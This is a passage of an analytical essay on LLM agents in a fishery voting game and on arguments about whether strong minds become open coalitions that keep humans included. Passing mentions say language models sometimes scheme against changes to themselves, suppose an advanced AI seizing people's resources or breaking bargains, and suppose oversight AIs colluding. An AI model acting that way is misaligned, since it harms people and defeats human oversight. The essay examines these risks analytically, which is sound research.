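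Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with 40 runs per condition. A run counted as a success if the group lasted all twelve rounds and nobody starved, even if the group had expelled someone. When fish were plentiful, the power to make laws raised the success rate from 52.5 to 75.0 percent. That difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

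In the harshest version, the lake eventually yields only 28 fish a round, enough for exactly four of the five agents. No run succeeded without laws, and only 2.5 percent did with them. The agents recognized what would save the group and often proposed it, but they voted it down. They passed 35.4 percent of the proposed catch limits but only 1.6 percent of the proposals whose preview named a member to expel. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, voted for its own proposals 85 percent of the time when the preview named another agent for removal, but only 3 percent when it named the proposer.

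They objected partly to the presentation. Rehm took one law and changed only when it would take effect. When it expelled someone at once, so that the preview named the victim, 8 percent of votes were in favour, compared with 55 percent when the expulsion would come later. In another test, adding one sentence raised the share of agents who accepted their own removal from 2.5 to 91 percent. Agents whose values shift this much with one sentence are a poor guide to what agents with firm values would agree to.

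Rehm also compared three remedies for the harshest version.

| Change to the rules | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 2.5% |
| One agent can enact any valid law alone | 15.0% |
| The agents reason at length before deciding | 27.5% |
| The group starts with 100 units in a common treasury | 27.5% |

The agent with sole power enacted every proposal to expel someone, but the group still failed in most runs, and the improvement over majority voting is not statistically significant. A ruler can break a deadlock but still choose the wrong law, or choose the right one too late. Groups survived much more often after expulsions in the first few rounds than after later ones, although healthy groups may have been quicker to act.

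These percentages come from one game. Comparing studies that use different games, models and measures of success cannot settle whether authority works better than retaliation. A fair comparison has to test several mechanisms on the same dilemmas, which is the purpose of CoopEval, a benchmark that *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) cites.

The two most successful remedies in Rehm's fishery were longer reasoning and a treasury. All eleven groups that succeeded with longer reasoning expelled someone, whereas ten of the eleven that succeeded with a treasury kept all five members. Agents with a treasury hardly ever proposed an expulsion. The treasury's 100 units could cover the final shortfall of seven fish a round for fourteen rounds, which is longer than the whole game. Yet most groups with a treasury failed too, because the agents still had to pass a law to share it out.

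## The argument that strong minds become open coalitions

Hobbes thought people could escape violence only by submitting to a common power. States have no such power over them, so his reasoning seems to call for a world state. Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), recommended a federation of free states instead. Its members would keep their own laws and commit to lasting peace, with no ruler to enforce the commitment. Kant expected the federation to grow around a single republic, if a powerful people formed one. The republic's citizens would be slow to agree to wars that they had to fight and pay for, and other states could join it one by one for their own security.

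Kant had several reasons for preferring a federation to a world state. In a state, one party makes laws and another obeys them, so many nations under one government would become a single nation, whereas Kant wanted to know how separate nations could live together. Existing states also refuse to give up their independence. And he feared that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a world government would become a despotism and finally collapse into anarchy. He admitted, though, that the members of a federation could go back to war at any time.

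Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), argues that Kant kept a world federation with coercive powers as the ideal and saw the voluntary league as a way to approach it, though many readers have concluded that he rejected world government altogether. On her reading, he objected to forcing states to join. People who have no state have no legal rights to lose, so Kant thought that even a bad state improves their position. Citizens of an existing state already have laws, and in a forced union the strongest members could replace those laws with worse ones. Kleingeld also traces the objection to Kant's belief in self-government, since people may want to be rid of their own despot without wanting to join a particular union on its terms.

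Kant hoped for a federation that would stay open to new members and later, by consent, gain the power to enforce its laws. Some theorists expect a strong mind to develop both features for selfish reasons.

### A mind that keeps admitting new goals

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher who publishes as tsvibt, reconstructed and criticised the argument that strong minds become open coalitions in *The cosmopolitan-Leviathan enthymeme* (2023). He uses "Leviathan" to mean a coalition of agents that agrees on a contract for working together and enforces it. A Leviathan is cosmopolitan if it includes a wide and growing range of agents. The claims he examines differ in strength: some people think that a strong mind should be a cosmopolitan Leviathan, others that it will tend to become one, and others that it must.

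An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise. In its simplest form, this one compares a fixed goal to a dictator. A strong mind has to be creative, and dictators stifle creativity, so a strong mind can't have a fixed goal. But a dictator can welcome better maps without welcoming rivals. The conclusion follows only if new understanding brings new goals with it. Benson-Tilsen adds this premise and sets out the full argument in twelve steps, which can be condensed to six:

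1. A mind starts with several goals, and it could pursue each of them better if it understood more.
2. Most of these goals are hard to satisfy, so the mind never runs out of reasons to learn.
3. New understanding brings new goals with it.
4. The old goals offer each newcomer a deal. They will share what they understand if it does the same and accepts later newcomers on the same terms. If it tries to take over the mind, they will destroy it.
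5. The old goals together are stronger than any one newcomer, so the newcomer accepts.
6. A group in full control could stop the learning once new goals cost it more than they brought. The other goals therefore prevent any group from gaining full control, and the mind keeps adding goals.

Suppose Maria takes up watercolours to further her ambition, because she needs better pictures of her buildings. After a year she loves painting for its own sake and wants an evening a week for it. She could suppress the new interest for the sake of her ambition, but then she would lose the pictures. She gives the evening to painting, and now has three goals competing for her time instead of two.

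The argument relies on each goal's self-interest, not on generosity. Each goal lets others in because it gains from doing so, and helps enforce the rules because it might otherwise lose its own place. If the argument worked, openness and enforcement would support each other.

### Must new understanding bring new goals?

Benson-Tilsen had tested the third step a year earlier, in *Does novel understanding imply novel agency values* (2022). One reason to accept it is that a mind has to rely on ideas that most of its parts don't understand. When an engineer tells Maria that a roof needs thicker columns, she can't easily tell whether the advice is neutral or reflects the engineer's taste. The parts of a mind that use an idea without understanding it are in a similar position. They could check the idea by working it out again, but that takes a lot of effort, and a spot check may miss choices that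 the facts don't settle.

Another reason is that a mind can tackle a problem too hard to solve directly by running a program that searches for a solution. The more the program must discover to succeed, the more likely a successful program is to have a general ability to keep discovering things. According to the essay, anything with that ability is probably a mind with goals of its own.

Goals also depend on the concepts that express them, as in Ngo's example of the believer who stops believing in souls. When the concepts change, someone or something has to translate the old goal into the new ones, and there may be several reasonable translations.

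The essay concludes that a mind that learns a great deal must either absorb the new understanding completely, which shifts its own values, or keep it separate, which lets in another agent whose goals conflict with its own.

These reasons make it plausible that new understanding often brings new goals, but they don't prove that it must. The essay accepts that a person who works out an idea alone has roughly the same agency before and after. Knowledge can also strengthen goals that already exist elsewhere. For example, scientists who were curious about radiation and hoped for abundant energy made nuclear weapons possible, and those weapons served states' much older goal of defeating their enemies. A cautious mind could also choose to act on a new idea only when it could clearly describe the consequences in its old concepts, though it would miss some opportunities.

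Learning may even reduce the number of goals. Ngo's essay *Value systematization* describes how an agent can come to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Maria might decide, for example, that her buildings and her children both matter to her because she wants people to have good homes. She would have learned something about herself and ended up with one goal instead of two. Ngo considers this the most plausible way for an advanced AI to acquire a far-reaching goal that would give it a reason to seize power.

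It is easier to defend the weaker claim that we should expect surprises from a mind that learns a lot. According to *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty*, learning can change how a mind's abilities connect to its effects on the world, so a correct model of the mind may become wrong. That possibility gives no reason to expect a growing coalition in particular.

### Goals as little people

Even if new goals do arrive, they have to be capable of making the deal in the fourth step. Benson-Tilsen objects that the argument treats goals as little people without saying so. Among other things, each goal would have to be able to:

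- recognise that new understanding would help it, and plan far enough ahead to seek it;
- make offers and threats that other goals believe, and notice when one of them breaks an agreement;
- use what another goal understands without absorbing it, as a client uses an engineer's advice;
- remain the same goal while the mind's concepts change;
- be separate enough from the other goals that one of them could lose control while another gained it.

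Few of the subagents that researchers have studied come close to being separate agents that can bargain. Dulberg's modules could not make each other offers, and nobody has observed bargaining between values inside a language model. People's goals also overlap too much to be clearly separate. Maria uses the same eye and hand for painting as for her work as an architect, so suppressing her love of painting for the sake of her ambition would damage her work too.

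The threat in the deal creates another difficulty, because old goals that can destroy a disobedient newcomer may also be able to make it work for nothing. Benson-Tilsen notes that a Leviathan able to enslave new goals could keep the values of its first members forever. The argument therefore works only if the coalition can punish newcomers for attempting a takeover but can't force them to hand over what they know. This is realistic between people, because an expert can work badly or hide what she knows. It is much less clear that a part of a mind could do so when other parts can inspect or alter it.

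### Why share power with a newcomer?

Benson-Tilsen adds a dilemma that depends on what kind of thing the new goals are. Suppose first that they are agents. If a newcomer can acquire some understanding, an existing member could probably acquire it too, and would then have no reason to give up any control in exchange for it. He bases this on the assumption that, roughly, whatever strategy one party uses to gain influence, another party with similar resources could use as well. He considers this assumption mostly true. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) discusses it as a question about humans and AI.

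The cosmopolitan argument would then work only if the agents fell in an odd middle range of ability. They must be strong enough to discover things the rest of the mind can't, but too limited for any of them to grow to understand everything itself.

The difficulty of learning explains why a mind would trade for understanding, but not why it would give up some control over its goals in return. Maria could spend five years becoming an engineer, but she hires one because it is cheaper. Goals in a mind may also do better to trade than to learn, and some members may be unable to understand a discovery however long they study it. But Maria pays the engineer a fee, not a say in how she raises her children. A mind might share control over its goals if that were the only thing a newcomer wanted.

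If the new goals are not agents, they can't negotiate, threaten or keep promises, so the explanation in terms of trade fails. The mind's values may still change as it learns, but Benson-Tilsen suspects that such changes usually carry out a higher-level goal that stays fixed. For example, when someone who wants to be fair learns that fairness requires more than she thought, she understands her goal in more detail but doesn't give it up for a rival one.

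He returned to this idea in *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), using the example of people who value government by parliament. They want parliament to decide questions of budget and law, including ones nobody has thought of yet, rather than favouring a particular budget or law. This commitment can stay the same while the decisions change, but it can last only if parliament can deal with new things. If parliament can't understand a powerful new technology, whoever does understand it can take power away from parliament. Parliament can't even suppress a new way of thinking without learning enough to recognise it.

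This argument for openness is better than the one about trading goals because it doesn't require every idea to be an agent, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A mind may have to be open to new ideas to survive and still never admit a new value system as a member. A parliament, for example, can learn to use a technology without giving its inventors seats, and its commitment to parliamentary rule is itself a fixed value.

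Many subagents, such as Dulberg's modules, may fall between the two cases. Those modules helped the whole agent explore, so a mind can gain from having several goals even if the modules pursuing them never bargain. But the designers built the modules in, so this benefit gives no reason to think that existing modules would choose to admit another.

### The human case

Benson-Tilsen accepts that something like the cosmopolitan argument works for human societies. People are similar in strength, know different things, depend on each other, care about each other and pick up each other's values. They are also the only known example of general intelligence, so their history might be good evidence about other minds.

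He thinks the argument works for humans because their skulls have a fixed size. No person can keep enlarging her brain, so humanity gets powerful new ideas mainly by producing new people, who bring their own values. If a few rulers could expand their minds without limit, they could make the discoveries themselves, and a society could be both creative and totalitarian.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, draw the opposite lesson from human history. They expect intelligence to grow like a city, with billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents working together in changing groups. In their view, each earlier leap in intelligence created a new kind of social unit. Primate intelligence increased with group size. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing and bureaucracy stored it in institutions. A Sumerian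 scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand how they affected the whole economy, but the system he served could do more than he could.

They also cite the "societies of thought" in reasoning models, which Evans and Agüera y Arcas helped to study, but the voices in those societies mostly sought the same answer.

The historical examples can't settle the disagreement, because they all concern creatures with limited brains, and Benson-Tilsen's explanation also predicts that such creatures would advance by forming societies. The two views differ about what happens once a single mind can grow much larger, and there is no historical case of that.

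AI systems have limits too. Signals take time to travel, so a very large AI might still divide its work among many partly independent agents. For such an AI, the predictions of Evans and colleagues are plausible. They describe an agent that copies itself for a difficult task, gives each copy a different part and later recombines the results. A group inside one agent could form when a problem required it and dissolve once it was solved.

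But such a group can have many members that all share one value system. A copy starts with the original's goals, and a member that disappears when its task is finished has no protected say in the group's decisions. The copies' goals might diverge if they learned different things for long enough, but whether they would then admit each other's new goals into the group depends on the same doubtful steps as before. A society of agents could therefore form, as forecast, without becoming a cosmopolitan Leviathan.

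### Keeping old members and admitting new ones

Ngo's *Coalitional agency* offers another reason to expect several value systems to survive in a strong mind. Simple early subagents may keep the influence they secured before smarter ones developed. Ngo expects this to become easier as a mind grows, because a more capable agent can find more deals that benefit everyone and can usually satisfy its earlier selves' wishes with little sacrifice. He also cites the United States, which began as a coalition of states and still balances their rights against the advantages of central power.

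A reader supported him by citing the Persian and Roman empires, which often respected the religions and customs of the peoples they ruled. Belonging to such an empire may have protected a community's way of life better than independence would have. The reader added that this leniency applied to those who surrendered.

These examples concern members that are already in the coalition or that it has absorbed. In a discussion of the essay, Ngo credited Garrabrant with showing him that he had combined two ideas. The first is that a coalition has obligations to its existing members. The second is that a large agent grows when smaller agents merge, rather than by creating new subagents. Ngo said he mainly meant the first.

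Guaranteeing early subagents a share can make a coalition less open, because they may use that share to keep out newcomers that threaten it. A coalition can both protect its old members and keep admitting new ones only if the newcomers bring enough to leave the old members no worse off. Ngo's argument therefore supports the survival of many values better than it supports continual growth in their number.

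It also allows that a single goal could win. If the drive to make goals simpler and more consistent had overwhelming bargaining power, the agent would end up maximising one simple thing. Another essay, *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* (2024), asks whether nearly every capable mind would develop into a utility maximiser that protects its goals from change. Language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to themselves, but the essay raises the possibility that they are imitating what people have predicted about AI. If so, their behaviour would be little evidence about minds in general.

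### When a coalition closes its doors

A simple calculation shows when existing members gain from admitting a newcomer. It is an illustration devised here, and none of the works discussed contains it. Suppose that *n* members divide a resource, such as computing time, into equal shares. The total is *T*, so each member has *T*/*n*. A newcomer would increase the total by a fraction *g*, and everyone would then receive

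(1 + *g*) × *T* / (*n* + 1).

This is more than *T*/*n* only if *g* is greater than 1/*n*, which means the newcomer has to add more than one existing member's share. The following numbers are invented.

| Members | Total | Added by the latest member | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | 76 | 16 | 19 |
| 5 | 85 | 9 | 17 |

The third member doubles the total, well above the required 50 percent, and raises everyone's share from 15 to 20. A fourth would add about 27 percent, less than the 33 percent required when there are three members, so everyone's share would fall to 19. The coalition therefore stops admitting members, although a fourth and a fifth would still increase the total.

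This exposes a gap in the sixth step of the cosmopolitan argument. No group has seized control here, yet all three members, including the one that joined last, want to stop admitting members. Preventing a takeover therefore doesn't keep a coalition open. The promise to accept later newcomers on the same terms might, but somebody would have to enforce it against the whole membership.

Unequal shares can solve the problem. If the fourth member receives 10, the other three receive 22 each instead of 20. The newcomer gains too if it would have had less than 10 outside. The existing members can gain from any positive *g* if the newcomer accepts less than it adds. The coalition would then have no fixed size limit.

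The agreement also has to last. Once the others depend on the newcomer, it may demand an equal share, which would leave them with 19. If they think the chance of this is below two in three, they should admit it, because their average result is then above 20. But if the newcomer might take everything, admission is worthwhile only if the chance of that is below one in eleven. The newcomer may also distrust the old members, who could learn what it knows and then cut its share. If it expects this, it may refuse to join. A trustworthy authority could make admission attractive to both sides, but one controlled by the old members might make the newcomer more suspicious.

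Kant thought that strangers have a right to visit a country and offer to deal with its people, but no right to settle there. The hosts may turn strangers away, unless doing so would destroy the strangers. European trading states had abused the right to visit. In India, they brought in soldiers under the pretext of setting up trading posts, then oppressed the inhabitants and stirred up wars. Kant therefore approved of the restrictions in China, which let foreigners approach but not enter, and in Japan, which admitted only the Dutch and kept them apart from its people. Trade could be valuable, but both countries had reason to doubt that the newcomers would only trade.

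If the existing members can learn what a newcomer understands, that limits how much the newcomer can demand. Suppose the three members could acquire the fourth's understanding by giving up 3. They would then have 73 to divide, or about 24.3 each, so admitting the newcomer would leave them better off only if it accepted less than 3. If learning required giving up almost nothing, a newcomer that offered only understanding could get almost nothing in return. Benson-Tilsen's objection is strongest in that case and weaker when understanding is hard to copy.

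### Would an advanced AI keep trading with humans?

Some people extend the cosmopolitan argument to relations between humans and AI. If strong minds gain from admitting new sources of understanding, they say, an advanced AI would keep humans around for their creativity. Benson-Tilsen answers that this doesn't follow, even if the argument about minds is correct, because humans are outside agents, very different from the goals inside an AI. Humans are also messy partners, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were the safest, most productive or easiest ones available.

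The inference needs at least three more premises. One is that humans can add something that the AI can't obtain more easily by learning it or by creating agents for the purpose. Human creativity may be unusual, but an AI that wanted variety could build many kinds of new agent and keep the most useful ones.

The second is that humans are worth more to the AI than the resources they use. Economists can show that two parties may gain from trade even if one is better at every task, but that result assumes that each party keeps what it owns if they don't trade. Suppose people contribute 2 to an AI's projects, while the land and energy that keep them alive would be worth 5 to it. If the AI can take the land and energy without much loss, it gains about 3. People would be safe in this case only if the AI would lose more than it gained by taking their resources, or if it valued people for some reason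 besides their work.

The third is that the AI would keep its side of a bargain as it grew stronger. Humans might secure good terms while the AI still needed them but have no way to enforce those terms later. Fearon found the same problem between a rising state and a declining one.

Ngo's view of commitments could help with the third premise. He hopes that advanced AIs will treat humans as he treats his own past selves, whose wishes he can now easily satisfy, though he warns against wishful thinking. If an AI cared about people even slightly, this ease would matter a great deal, because in a future with vast resources, a tiny share might be enough for everyone alive to live well. But if an AI didn't care at all, the small size of that share would give it no reason to help, and humans are not an AI's past selves in the way that a child is an adult's past self. The reader who praised the lenient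 empires had a similar reservation, that a superintelligence made up of a coalition might respect human values no more than people respect the values of ants.

Evans and colleagues look to institutions for protection. They compare the usual way of training AI, in which people reward good answers, to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. A court functions because the roles of judge, lawyer and juror have clear rules, whoever fills them, and Evans and colleagues want similar roles for AI agents. People would still fill some of these roles. Governments would use AI systems with explicit values, such as fairness and due process, to check the AI systems of private firms and other branches of government. For example, a labour department's AI could examine a company's hiring program for discrimination.

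This proposal describes a way to keep humans included, but doesn't show that strong AIs would include them anyway. It may be more promising than relying on the value of human creativity, because people can start building the institutions while AI systems still depend on people. Its weak point is that the AIs meant to check each other could make deals instead. If they found it easier to agree among themselves than to fight over human interests, a balance of power between them would protect people only if some of the AIs cared about people or if people could still make them comply.
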